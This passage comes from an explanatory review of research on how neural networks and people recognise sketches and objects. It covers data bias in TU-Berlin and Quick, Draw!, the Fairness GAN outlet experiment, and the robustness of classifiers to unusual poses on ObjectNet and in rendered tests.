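| Also a phrase containing the name, or part of the name | 75.5% |
| Also synonyms | 78.0% |
| Also closely related words, by the loosest rule | 83.3% |

The gap between the strictest and the loosest rule is 16 points, about nine times Sketch-a-Net's lead over people. To choose among the rules, the researchers showed other people drawings with the labels that each rule would accept and asked whether they agreed. The rule that included synonyms received clearly the highest average rating, 1.93 on a scale from −2 to 2.

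They then compared people under that rule with a sketch classifier on 1,204 drawings. People named 76.7% correctly and the classifier 88.0%. Sarvadevabhatla and colleagues attributed the difference to the classifier choosing from a closed list while people could type anything. Someone who sees a walking figure may well type "man", which describes the drawing but doesn't match the label "person walking". The classifier was furthest ahead on that class and others such as scorpion and revolver, and people were furthest ahead on dragon, owl, mouse and horse. People might have narrowed the gap if they had seen the list, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

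The 2015 result shows that a network can learn how a particular group of people draws 250 things. It can then name new drawings by the same group slightly more accurately than people who have not seen the collection.

### Odd angles and extra objects among the errors

TU-Berlin does contain some unusual drawings, and later research looked at how a classifier handled them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A hierarchical residual network with compact triplet-center loss for sketch recognition*, built a network that scored 76.14% on the full collection, using the same three-part split, and examined some of the drawings it misclassified.

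They found four common features. Some of the drawings were very poor, and some, including an elephant and a keyboard, showed the object from a very different angle. Others had what the researchers call redundant objects, such as water coming out of a fire hydrant. The last group showed an unusual subtype of the class, such as a digital clock among ordinary alarm clocks. Two of these features, the different angles and the extra objects, are departures from the typical picture that one would expect to find here, since few drawings in the training data have them.

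This is weak evidence about how much each feature matters, because Wang and colleagues show only selected examples. They don't count how many errors fall into each group, or how often the network succeeds on drawings with the same features. Their other example of a redundant object is a door on a house, which is a normal part of a house. Extra marks may also help people. Players in the 2018 guessing game sometimes typed "pot of gold at the end of the rainbow" for a rainbow, which still contains the right word.

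Wang and colleagues add that people usually can't recognise the drawings that their network got wrong, which would mean that the main problem was the drawings and not what the network had learned. But they did not report testing people on those drawings, and the results of the guessing game suggest otherwise. The classifier there got 12.0% of the 1,204 drawings wrong, and people correctly named about three-quarters of those. On the full collection, people would probably name a smaller share of the drawings that the classifier got wrong, because the most ambiguous classes had already been removed from the guessing game's set.

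## 2016 to 2018: Quick, Draw! and the drawings it failed to recognise

In November 2016 Google released Quick, Draw!, a web game in which people draw for a neural network, whereas the workers who made the TU-Berlin sketches drew for other people. By August 2017 twenty million players had made 800 million drawings, according to Jana and Lovejoy. Google published about 50 million of them in 345 classes, an average of about 146,000 per class, compared with 80 in TU-Berlin. Despite their size, the classes may still lack variety, because the rules of the game influence what people draw and how much of it the game saves.

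### A round of the game

A player reads a word, such as "owl", and has 20 seconds to draw it with a mouse or a finger. The network guesses while the player is still drawing, and the game announces each guess, as in "I see bread…pool…purse", an example Quartz gave in 2017. The guesses depend on the order and direction of the strokes as well as on the lines themselves. Wrong guesses carry no penalty. When a guess matches the word, the player earns a point and the round ends. A game consists of six randomly chosen words. On the results screen, Google shows players which of their drawings the network recognised, next to other people's drawings that the network rated as similar.

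The *Quick, Draw!* page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data, documents the public collection. Each record holds the word the player was asked to draw, the time, a code for the country the player was in, the position and timing of every stroke, and a "recognized" flag that marks whether the game's network guessed the drawing. In the page's example, a player in Malaysia drew an aircraft carrier on 28 March 2017, and the network guessed it.

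The flag is a more lenient measure than the accuracy figures for TU-Berlin. Sketch-a-Net gave one answer for each finished drawing, whereas the game's network can make many guesses as the player draws, and the flag is positive if any of them is right. The extra guesses help where classes overlap, such as "mug", "cup" and "coffee cup", which are all on the game's list. A network that guesses "cup" first may still guess "mug" a second later.

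Each drawing's label is the word the player was given, so it is wrong whenever the player misunderstands the word. Deselaers and Walker (2018) report in *Introducing the Kaggle "Quick, Draw!" Doodle Recognition Challenge* that some players given the word "seesaw" drew a saw.

### Hasty and unfinished drawings

The time limit favours drawings with few lines. The median drawing took 86 seconds in TU-Berlin but only 9.6 seconds among the 2.6 billion Quick, Draw! sketches studied in *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026). In ten seconds a player can draw an outline and perhaps one or two distinctive parts. Quartz's reporter, who browsed the collection the day after its release, thought that players tended to draw the simplest and most traditional versions of things, and found few campfires seen from the air and no popsicles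 shaped like a baseball mitt. This is one person's impression, without counts, but it fits Sangkloy and colleagues' counts of the TU-Berlin buses and calculators, which people had far more time to draw.

The 9.6 seconds also reflect the rule that a correct guess ends the round. Begley (2016), in *Google's AI Game Can Guess What You Are Drawing*, describes drawing a power outlet that the network guessed before Begley had added the sockets. The game would have saved that drawing as a recognised power outlet without sockets. Deselaers and Walker, who worked at Google, consider such cases "probably fairly common" among recognised drawings. They say that some are nearly complete and others show only a fraction of the object, but they give no percentages.

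Players usually draw outlines first, so an early stop mostly removes details and makes some pictures more ambiguous than the player intended. An outlet without sockets is a rectangle, which could equally be the start of a door, a picture frame or a passport. A classifier trained on the saved picture gets the label "power outlet" for a shape that fits all of these. As with the mug seen from above, more drawings collected in the same way would not help.

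Nagy, Török and Orbán (2018), in *Semantic Compression of Episodic Memories*, found two limits in the Quick, Draw! data when they used it to model human memory. They wanted to reproduce a 1932 experiment in which people saw ambiguous sketches, each with one of two names, and later redrew them from memory. The redrawn sketches shifted towards the name the person had been given. Nagy and colleagues trained a network on 75,000 drawings of each class they used, but they had to leave out many pairs of objects because so many drawings were half-finished. Some of the 1932 designs were unusual forms of common classes and did not occur in the data at all, despite the tens of thousands of drawings per class. They attributed this to players' tendency to draw prototypical examples.

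If the network doesn't recognise a drawing, the player keeps going until time runs out. According to Deselaers and Walker, some players add details, while others scribble over the drawing and start again. Under these rules, conventional drawings tend to stay short and clean, while unconventional ones tend to fill with extra marks. Extra marks may then become a sign of failure, even if the first few lines were good.

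In *Quick, Stat!*, Fernandez-Fernandez, Victores and colleagues (2019) examined all 364,409 drawings of mountains, books and whales then in the Quick, Draw! collection. They trained their own network on 10,000 drawings per class and used its output as a quality score for each drawing. Mountains averaged about two strokes, and extra strokes lowered their scores. Books averaged about seven strokes, more than whales, and scored lowest of the three. More detailed whales scored higher on average.

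A two-stroke mountain may score well because two strokes are the clearest way to draw a mountain. Alternatively, the complicated mountains may include many drawings that the game's network had failed to recognise, so the players kept adding lines. Fernandez-Fernandez and colleagues did not compare recognised with unrecognised drawings, so their figures can't separate these explanations. The game's rules can't be the whole explanation, because they also apply to whales. The score is also a limited measure of quality, because the network that produced it only had to distinguish three very different things.

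The same study found fewer outliers than the researchers expected from an open online game. Google says it moderated the drawings individually, but Fernandez-Fernandez and colleagues point out that there is no account of how this was done. If the moderators removed drawings that looked wrong to them, they may also have removed some that were unusual but legitimate.

### Drawing what the network already knows

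A player earns a point only if the network recognises the drawing, and the network has learned from earlier players' drawings. This could create a feedback loop. Most players draw the usual form, so the network learns that form best. Players who draw something else fail and see the usual form on the results screen. If they copy it next time, the data become even more uniform. Google tells players on its site that "the more you play with it, the more it will learn", which suggests that new drawings are used in training.

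A Vice writer describes the first half of such a loop. The writer drew a pig from the side, and the network kept guessing "dog". The game then showed examples of drawings it would have recognised, mostly pigs' faces seen from the front. A player asked to draw a pig again would know to draw it that way. Microsoft's design guidance page *Image recognition* shows that the game still gave this kind of feedback in July 2020. Its example is a set of drawings from which the network had learned to recognise avocados.

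The second half of the loop, in which players change how they draw, is an inference. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) tested the feedback on 1,150 players. Some saw training examples of the thing they had tried to draw, and others saw similar drawings from other classes. When the network had failed, players who saw examples of the right class felt they understood the system better and rated it more capable. The experiment measured these opinions, but not whether players drew differently afterwards.

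The rules also limit how strong this effect can be. Each game uses six random words out of 345, so a player who fails on "pig" will play more than 57 games on average before the word comes up again, and few people will get to correct a particular drawing. Players might instead learn a general lesson, such as drawing the plainest version of everything, but many probably start with that idea, as the TU-Berlin workers did. The public data can't settle the question, because each record identifies the drawing but not the player.

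Filtering by the recognized flag can narrow the data even if no player changes their style. Pera and colleagues, for example, had only recognised drawings. If the invented shoe classifier from the first section filtered 1,000 new shoes, in the same proportions as its training set, it would keep 931 sneakers and only 10 other shoes. The share of other shoes would fall from 5% to about 1%, and a new classifier trained on what remained would be even less likely to learn them. Google's public release avoids this problem because it includes unrecognised drawings, but anyone who uses the flag to clean the data brings it back.

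In 2018 Deselaers and Walker announced a competition designed to get round the game's labelling errors. Entrants trained classifiers on the game's drawings, but Google tested them on drawings that people had labelled by hand and that came from a different distribution, so a classifier could not do well merely by reproducing the game's mistakes. Many other tests on the data use training and test drawings from the same source. For instance, *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* (2017) divides the game's drawings in each class into 70,000 for training, 2,500 for tuning and 2,500 for testing, so the test drawings are as hasty and as often incomplete as the training drawings.

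### One style of shoe

The best-known example of a narrow class in Quick, Draw! is the shoe. The claim that the network learned only one sneaker-like style comes from an analysis of more than 115,000 drawings, in which that style was "overwhelmingly represented". Jana and Lovejoy don't give the sneakers' share of the drawings, or the network's accuracy on sneakers, boots or high heels, so it's unclear whether the network failed on every other kind of shoe or just most of them.

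Google has used the example to teach the public about biased data. A video that Quartz described in a later article calls the problem interaction bias, in which people bias a program through the way they use it. In the video, users drew a man's shoe, so the system did not recognise high heels as shoes. Google News Initiative, the company's programme for journalists, uses the example in a thought experiment that starts by asking readers to picture a shoe. Neither gives a measurement to support the claim, so the example is better evidence of how lopsided a class can be than of how badly the network performed.

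Even if only one drawing in a hundred showed a high heel (an invented figure), the collection would contain more than 1,000 high heels. That is over ten times as many examples as TU-Berlin has for an entire class, and networks learned most of those classes reasonably well. If a network can't recognise a high heel after 1,000 examples, the cause is probably that training gave them too little weight, rather than that there were too few. Reweighting, one of the remedies that Jana and Lovejoy list, could correct this.

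The list of classes also affects which drawings are recognised. Quick, Draw! has separate classes for flip-flops and roller skates, so a sandal drawn for "shoe" may look more like a flip-flop. High heels have no class of their own, so failures to recognise them are harder to explain this way.

### Chairs and mugs by country

Google's team and the artist Kyle McDonald also looked for differences between countries by overlaying thousands of drawings of the same thing. The lines form a recognisable picture if people draw alike and blur if they don't. Cats, trees, rainbows and skulls often looked much the same across cultures. But chairs faced forward in some countries and sideways in others, and mug handles pointed in opposite directions. Sandwiches formed a clear shape in some places and a jumble of lines elsewhere. Google's *A look at one billion drawings from around the world* also reports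 differences in the number of scoops people draw on an ice cream cone and the order in which they draw the lines of a star.

These overlays are good for spotting patterns but poor for measuring them. A jumbled overlay may mean that each player drew an untidy sandwich, or that players drew several kinds of tidy sandwich that don't line up. The overlays also don't show what proportion of a country's players drew the local form.

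Some of these differences are easier to handle than others. Mirroring every mug in the training data would cover both directions of the handle, but mirroring a side view of a chair would not produce a front view. To learn the front view, a network needs drawings by people who draw chairs that way.

The drawings that Quick, Draw! collects depend on who plays. Jana and Lovejoy sorted the data by country and found that the United States and Europe dominated it, which they attribute partly to the game being available only in English at the time. Among countries where English isn't the main language, Brazil and Thailand were unusually well represented. A form that nearly everyone in a country draws can therefore be rare in the whole collection if that country has few players.

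### Power outlets in Britain and Canada

Error rates by country are available for drawings of power outlets. In November 2016 a Reddit user complained that the game hadn't recognised a drawing of an outlet because it showed the British kind, with three rectangular holes. *Fairness GAN* (Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) cites this post as the reason for choosing outlets. The researchers, at IBM, were developing a way to make training data fairer between groups of people, and they used the outlets as a stand-in for tests marked by computer. The drawing stood for the exam paper, whether the game recognised it stood for the mark, and the player's country stood for the trait that ought not to affect the mark. They compared Britain with Canada because the two countries had contributed similar numbers of outlet drawings.

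Although the numbers for Canada and Britain are similar, the game's network could also learn the Canadian outlet from a great many American drawings, because Canadian and American outlets look alike. Americans were the largest group of players, but their drawings did not help the network learn the British form.

Sattigeri and colleagues turned the strokes into 64 by 64 pixel images and trained a classifier on 90% of them to predict whether the game had recognised each drawing. They tested it on the other 10%.

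| | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Recognised drawings that the classifier rejected | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| Unrecognised drawings that the classifier accepted | 26.4% | 37.0% |

The first row shows how often the classifier disagreed with the flag, which is different from the game's own error rate. The classifier predicted whether the game had recognised a drawing and did not name the object itself. The 7.2% in the second row are British drawings that the game recognised but the classifier predicted it would miss. The game's network also had information that the classifier lacked, such as the order of the strokes, and it could guess repeatedly as the drawing grew.

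The game's recognition rates can nevertheless be calculated from the table. The overall error is an average of the two lower rows, weighted by the shares of drawings the game did and didn't recognise. If r is the recognised share, then for Britain 11.0% = r × 7.2% + (1 − r) × 26.4%. This gives an r of about 80%, so the game failed to recognise roughly 20% of the British outlets in the test. The same calculation gives a failure rate of about 9% for Canada. This difference is the most direct evidence in the experiment that British players did worse.

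These shares also affect how to interpret the first row. A program that always answered "recognised" would be wrong on about 20% of British and 9% of Canadian outlets, and the trained classifier roughly halved both figures. Most of the gap in overall error therefore comes from the larger number of British failures it had to predict, so the first row is weak evidence of whether the classifier treated the countries differently.

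The second row is better evidence of that. Among drawings that the game had recognised, the classifier rejected British ones nearly four times as often as Canadian ones. It made the opposite mistake more often with Canadian drawings, accepting 37% of those that the game had failed to recognise. Both differences would arise if the classifier had learned to associate the Canadian form with success. A classifier that predicts the game's mark from an outlet's appearance reproduces part of the advantage that the game gave to one form.

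The failure rates don't prove that British sockets caused the British failures. Sattigeri and colleagues averaged the recognised and unrecognised drawings from each country separately. The recognised British drawings tended to show a single square socket with three holes, and the recognised Canadian ones showed two sockets with slots for flat blades. So by the time of these drawings, the game had learned the British form well enough to recognise many of them. The averages of the unrecognised drawings had no visible structure for either country. Those drawings could have been scribbles, or clear drawings in many different styles, and the averages don't show which. To find out, someone would have to sort the unrecognised drawings by the kind of socket they show and compare the failure rates within each country.

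The country code adds some uncertainty because it gives the player's location. A Canadian student in London who draws a Canadian outlet counts as British. Such cases would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### An attempt to close the gap

Sattigeri and colleagues tried to correct the data rather than the classifier. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces artificial pictures and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, which forces the first to make them more realistic. Here, the first network received a country and some random numbers, and produced a drawing of an outlet along with a flag. The researchers added a component that learned to predict the country from the flag, and trained the first network to make this as difficult as possible. A flag in the artificial data should therefore reveal little about which country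 the drawing came from.

They tried two versions of this rule. The first applied to all the artificial drawings, and the second only to those with a positive flag, to give people with recognised drawings the same chance in both countries. For each version, they trained a new classifier on the artificial data and tested it on the same real drawings as before.

The second version narrowed the gap between the countries, as intended. The share of recognised drawings that the classifier rejected fell from 7.2% to 3.5% for Britain and from 1.9% to 1.1% for Canada, cutting the difference from 5.3 to 2.4 percentage points. But the share of unrecognised drawings that the classifier accepted rose from 26% to 42% for Britain and from 37% to 49% for Canada. The table below applies these rates to 1,000 drawings from each country, using the recognised shares of 80% for Britain and 91% for Canada.

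| Errors per 1,000 drawings | Britain, original data | Britain, artificial data | Canada, original data | Canada, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised, but rejected | 57 | 28 | 17 | 10 |
| Not recognised, but accepted | 52 | 83 | 34 | 45 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 110 | 111 | 51 | 55 |

For Britain, the correction removed 29 errors of one kind and added 31 of the other. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. In an exam, fewer British candidates would fail undeservedly, but more candidates from both countries would pass when they should have failed.

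Much of the improvement may come from the classifier accepting drawings more readily from both countries. Lowering the score a drawing needs to pass would also reduce wrong rejections and increase wrong acceptances in both countries, without any artificial data. Sattigeri and colleagues don't report that comparison for the second version. The classifier also still rejected recognised British drawings about three times as often as Canadian ones, so the relative gap between the countries remained large.

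The first version doubled the overall error to 22.0% for Britain, tripled it to 15.7% for Canada, and widened the gap in wrong rejections to 6.1 points. The researchers suspect that equal treatment in this broader sense would have required distorting the individual drawings too much.

On average, the artificial British drawings had some of the Canadian double socket, and the artificial Canadian ones had some of the British square. The method weakened the link between an outlet's shape and its country by mixing the shapes, but it added no new drawings by people who use British outlets.

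## Since 2018: Familiar objects from unusual angles

The outlet drawings from Britain and Canada can't show how much an unusual form alone hurts recognition, because different people drew them. The effect of angle is easier to isolate, because researchers can show one object in many poses while changing little else. Since 2018, some have rotated three-dimensional computer models and made a realistic picture, called a rendering, of each pose. Others have paid people to photograph real objects in assigned positions.

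### A random search for poses that fail

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested Inception-v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet photographs to recognise 1,000 classes. It classified 77% of new photographs correctly. They bought about 100 3D models of objects found in traffic and kept the 30 best, including 20 vehicles, such as a school bus. They first rendered each object from 36 ordinary views, and the network classified 83% of these images correctly, so the artificial look of the pictures can't explain much of the later results.

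A pose in this experiment is six numbers, three for the object's rotation and three for its position, including its distance from the camera. A program rendered every object in many random poses against plain grey, under three kinds of lighting, and recorded the network's classification each time. The network correctly classified the median object in only 3.09% of its poses.

This figure reflects distance from the camera as well as rotation. The correct answers were concentrated in close poses, so many of the failures may come from objects that looked very small. The random search also gave an upside-down bus as much weight as an upright one, so the figure shows how few of all possible poses the network could handle, but not how often it would fail on a street.

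In a second experiment, the researchers took 100 random poses of each object that the network had named correctly and changed one of the numbers describing the pose at a time. The table gives medians across the objects.

| What changed | Share of changes that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw (as a car turns on a road) | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | 83% | 8.0° |
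| Roll (onto its side) | 81% | 9.2° |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Position, left or right | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Position, up or down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

Yaw did the least harm of the three rotations. It is also the rotation that varies most in photographs of vehicles, since vehicles stay on their wheels. The small angles in the last column were measured from random poses that the network happened to get right, some of which were probably close to the limit of what it could recognise. They don't show that turning a normally viewed bus by eight degrees fools the network.

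To test whether the failures carried over to other networks, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses of each object that Inception-v3 had misnamed with a confidence of at least 0.9. Two other networks trained on ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet-50, misnamed 99.9% and 99.4% of them. But AlexNet also misnamed 99.67% of random poses of these objects, so its result is almost no evidence that the failures carried over. The specific wrong labels carried over less often. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors and ResNet-50 in 27.7%, still far more than chance would produce among 1,000 classes.

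The researchers also tested YOLOv3, which finds and names objects in scenes and was trained on a different photograph collection. It failed on 75.5% of the poses for the 13 objects whose classes it was trained to recognise, so the weakness was not limited to networks trained on ImageNet. Both collections consist of photographs that people chose to take, and Alcorn and colleagues suggest that both may lack uncommon poses. They also suggest that the networks may be too sensitive to small changes even within common poses. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

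### Household objects in assigned positions

Experiments with renderings leave open whether real photographs cause the same trouble. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had Mechanical Turk workers photograph things in their own homes. Each worker received the name of an object, one of four rooms, one of three camera positions (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. The worker's phone showed an animation of a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into the required position. The worker then lined the object up with the box, usually to within about 20 degrees. Workers saw no example pictures because they might have copied them.

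The researchers kept 50,000 photographs, covering 313 classes, for the ObjectNet test set. In 23% of the 95,824 originals, the worker had photographed a screen instead of an object. ObjectNet's licence forbids training on it. Six networks published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet than on ImageNet's own test. One of them, ResNet-152, correctly named the object in only 29% of the photographs.

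It is harder to tell how much of this fall comes from angle. Barbu and colleagues compared accuracy in the best and worst settings and found gaps of about 20 points for rotation, 15 for camera position and 15 for the room. But they ranked the settings within each class before averaging over the classes, which produces a gap even if a setting makes no difference. Each class has about 41 photographs per room, so with an accuracy near 29%, chance alone would probably separate the best of four rooms from the worst by more than ten points. The gaps are therefore weak evidence about each setting, although the overall fall is real.

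Clutter is a competing explanation. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, whereas ObjectNet photographs often show several, so a network might name the table in a photograph labelled "banana". Barbu and colleagues had described many of their backgrounds as not particularly cluttered, but neither they nor Borji counted the objects. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and showed the networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

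*Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021), a longer version of the study, reports an overall gain of 10 to 15 points over Barbu and colleagues' published scores, and 20 to 30 points over Borji's own runs on whole photographs. The larger gain is the more consistent comparison, because the same code produced both scores, but the smaller one better indicates how much of the original drop disappears. Borji estimates that even a 30-point gain over the published scores would leave a gap of at least 15 points.

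Cropping also makes the object larger in the picture, so the gain doesn't come only from removing clutter. Borji found wrong labels, hands covering objects, dim light and unusual examples of a class, so angle doesn't explain all of the remaining gap either. In a pilot by Barbu and colleagues, seven annotators scored about 95%, but they had to say which objects were present in a scene, which is easier than matching one particular label.

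### ObjectNet scores in 2025

Networks trained on billions of web pictures have since closed most or all of the gap, depending on how it is measured. *Perception Encoder* (April 2025) describes a network that learned to match 5.4 billion web pictures with their accompanying text, then trained further on 22 million videos. The network classifies a photograph by picking the class whose written name matches it most closely, so it needs no labelled examples. Its reported accuracy is 88.2% on ObjectNet and 85.4% on ImageNet. The two tests cover different classes, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that ObjectNet's unusual photographs are easier to classify.

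*DINOv3* (August 2025) describes a network that learns from pictures alone. Its developers trained one final layer on ImageNet's labels and tested the result on ObjectNet. They did the same with older and rival networks.

| Network and method, tested in 2025 | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, final layer trained on ImageNet | 87.3% | 66.4% |
| DINOv3, final layer trained on ImageNet | 88.4% | 79.0% |
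| Perception Encoder, final layer trained on ImageNet | 89.3% | 80.2% |
| Perception Encoder, matched to class names, smallest version | 78.4% | 71.9% |
| Perception Encoder, matched to class names, largest version | 85.4% | 88.2% |

The largest Perception Encoder did about eight points worse on ObjectNet when it used a final layer trained on ImageNet than when it matched pictures to names. Perhaps a layer that learns only from ImageNet's typical views brings some of their bias back. The two teams may also have scored the test differently, for instance if one let the network choose from a longer list of classes. The smallest version still did worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, so the size of the network seems to matter as well as the type of training data.

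### Turning in the picture plane and turning in depth

An object can appear at an unusual angle in several ways. Rotation in the picture plane, like turning a photograph on a table, changes the object's orientation but hides none of its visible parts. Rotation in depth turns the object towards or away from the viewer, which hides some surfaces and reveals others. Some rotations in depth also cause foreshortening, which makes the object look shorter in the picture. A violin whose long axis points straight at the viewer appears as a small, rounded shape.

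Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, compared the first two on 38 networks. They rendered 17 objects, including a tank, a forklift and a park bench, on three backgrounds, rotating them in two-degree steps around three axes. They chose objects that a standard network named correctly more than 90% of the time within ten degrees of upright, so failures at larger angles had to come mainly from the rotation.

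All 38 networks did worse on the unusual poses, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points and averaging 29.5. The networks trained on the most pictures generally had the smallest drops, while the type of network and the training method made little difference. The best network was trained on 300 million pictures, including rotated copies. Another network, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs without rotated copies, did not beat it.

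Most networks did only slightly worse when the object was turned in depth than when it was turned in the picture plane. The difference was clearer for the strongest networks, which handled the whole range of picture-plane rotations fairly well but still had trouble with rotation in depth. This is probably because tilted copies of photographs, like mirrored ones, add no new views of an object.

When objects were rotated in depth, accuracy was lowest at 90 degrees, not 180. A quarter-turn often shows the roof, the underside or one end, while a half-turn may show a familiar outline upside down. Some failures at these angles are unavoidable. Abbas and Deny note that a jeep seen from below could be any sort of car, and that people would also misname a hammerhead shark whose head is hidden. Other mistakes look avoidable, such as when the best network mistook a cannon at 90 degrees for a harp or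 a guillotine.

Networks do even worse when unusual angles are combined with other changes. Turning the object around all three axes at once lowered accuracy by another 6 to 16.5 points, and shrinking the turned object lowered it further. Multiplying a network's accuracy on turned objects by its accuracy on shrunken ones predicted most of these results. If a network gets 80% of turned objects and 90% of small ones right, for example, the rule predicts 72% for small, turned objects. The rule treats the two difficulties as independent, so each further departure from the typical picture lowers the predicted accuracy again.

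The losses were much smaller on real objects. Abbas and Deny tested the networks on about 10,000 pictures from videos filmed by workers walking around ordinary objects. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower on average than on photographs that mostly show the usual views, and four networks did about equally well on both. Someone who walks around a chair sees its back but seldom its underside, so these videos contain few of the poses that caused the most errors in the renderings.

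### How people cope when they can only glance

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, ran the same test on people and machines. They used 147 renderings of 51 objects on plain backgrounds, 51 of them upright and 96 in odd poses. Each person or machine chose between two names for the object, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The wrong name was usually one that another network, EfficientNet, had scored as plausible for that picture.

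Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve saw it for 150. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed, to stop the brain from processing the image further. Then the two names appeared, and people had unlimited time to answer. Afterwards everyone saw the same pictures again with the names alongside and no time limit, and answered in two seconds on average.

| | People, 40 ms | People, 150 ms | People, no limit | Five image classifiers |
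|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 90.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Odd pose | 69.8% | 88.4% | 98.9% | 67.1% |

With enough time, people recognised objects in odd poses as well as upright ones. With only 40 milliseconds, they did nearly as badly as the classifiers. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that the brain needs extra processing to name an object in an odd pose. Earlier research suggests that signals travel mainly in one direction through the visual system for about the first 80 milliseconds. After that, later areas send signals back to earlier ones, and the flickering noise seems to interrupt this exchange. Alternatively, the brain may gather more evidence the longer it looks. The classifiers in the test could not do this, because they process every picture in one pass of fixed length.

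People in the unlimited condition had more time and also saw the two names while they looked. Liter and Bülthoff found in 1997 that an odd view no longer slows people down when they read the name first, so some of the recovery to 98.9% may come from the names. The rise from 69.8% to 88.4% is better evidence that time helps, because those two groups differed only in how long they saw the pictures.

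The way the poses were selected also made the test harder for machines. The researchers included 45 of the 96 odd poses because EfficientNet had misnamed them, and networks tend to make the same mistakes. The five classifiers scored 54.2% on those 45 poses and 80.0% on the rest, which EfficientNet had named correctly. People without a time limit scored close to 100% on both sets, so they did better than the classifiers even on the fairer one.

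Hurried people and classifiers can score similarly on odd poses while making different mistakes. Someone who is right on 69.8% of the poses and a classifier that is right on 67.1% would both succeed or both fail on about 57% of them by chance (0.698 × 0.671 + 0.302 × 0.329). Ollikka and colleagues measured agreement beyond this level and found that the classifiers' errors overlapped with one another's much more than with people's. All the classifiers took a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people who glimpsed it recognised it from its overall structure. Hurried people confused jellyfish with lampshades, but the classifiers could use the pattern on the body.

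The researchers also tested vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Among the 2024 versions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on odd poses, about as well as people without a time limit, while GPT-4o scored 84.8% and Claude 3 Opus 45.8%. Gemini may have done better because it was trained on more varied pictures, or because its training data included these particular objects, which were available online.

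One old idea is that people turn an object in their minds until it looks familiar. Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, review the evidence from the 1970s. People compared two pictures of a shape made of cubes, and the time they needed grew in proportion to the angle between the two views, corresponding to a rotation speed of about 60 degrees per second. Rotation in depth took no longer than rotation in the picture plane.

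In their own experiment, people had to tell a shape from its mirror image and could turn one of the shapes with a thumbstick. They made about one turn per trial, averaging 73 degrees, and typically stopped within 45 degrees of a match. Naming an object such as a violin is a different task, but if it works similarly, a person would need only a rough alignment with a familiar view.

### Which views unsettle large pretrained models

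People also had trouble with foreshortening. Ollikka and colleagues noticed that many of the pictures people got wrong after seeing them for 40 milliseconds showed an object with its long axis pointing at the viewer, such as a violin, a corkscrew or a crib. Others hid a telltale part, such as the face of a watch. These observations come from selected pictures, without counts, but the results of a study of nine large pretrained models are consistent with them.

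In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's internal description of an object (a list of numbers, as in Sketch-a-Net) changes when the camera moves slightly. They compared the list for each view with the lists for neighbouring views, and called a view unstable if its average difference was among the largest 3% for that model and dataset. They used renderings of 8,200 household products, each from 72 directions five degrees apart, and real videos of common objects.

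They then sorted the unstable views into two groups. Some were accidental views, such as a painting seen from the edge, which looks like a line. The rest were views that were probably rare in the model's training data, such as an unusual side of a cushion. They also measured how often the right class was among the five best guesses of CLIP, an earlier model that matches pictures to text.

| | Stable views | Rare views | Accidental views |
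|---|---|---|---|
| Renderings of household products | 68.7% | 42.6% | 3.0% |
| Frames from real videos | 93.8% | 90.5% | 75.5% |

Accidental views were by far the hardest, especially among the renderings. The video frames test the effect of angle less cleanly, because some of those classed as accidental showed a partly covered object. The nine models also agreed much more about accidental views than about rare ones. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of views that both put in a group by the number that at least one did. The average was 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for rare ones. This is what one would expect if accidental views, like the mug seen from above, lack information that any model would need, while success on rare views depends on a model's training data.

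These separate experiments suggest that strong networks find picture-plane rotation easiest, rotation in depth harder, and views straight along an object's length or flat side hardest. The order may be different for people, who took no longer with depth rotations of the cube shapes than with picture-plane rotations.

Even small changes in viewpoint can reduce accuracy. Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, gave seven pretrained models labelled photographs from one direction and had them mark the outlines of similar objects as the camera moved by up to 90 degrees. All seven lost the most accuracy over the first small turns. Only TIPS lost more than a tenth of its original score in a single step of 15 degrees. DINOv3 did best throughout. The task tested whether the models could find an object's pixels,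 not whether they could name the object.

*DINOv3* also tested whether models could match the same point on an object, such as a corner, between two views. The DINOv3 model found 64.4% of the matches and Perception Encoder found 39.9%, although Perception Encoder had a slightly higher ObjectNet score. A network can therefore name objects seen from odd angles without reliably matching their parts between views.

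### Drawings from odd angles

All of these tests of networks used photographs, renderings or video frames, which give a network more information than a drawing does. The classifiers that recognised a rotated jellyfish could use its surface pattern, but an outline drawing from the same angle might show only a lampshade shape. Foreshortening should make objects even harder to recognise in a line drawing, which usually lacks the shading that reveals depth in a photograph.

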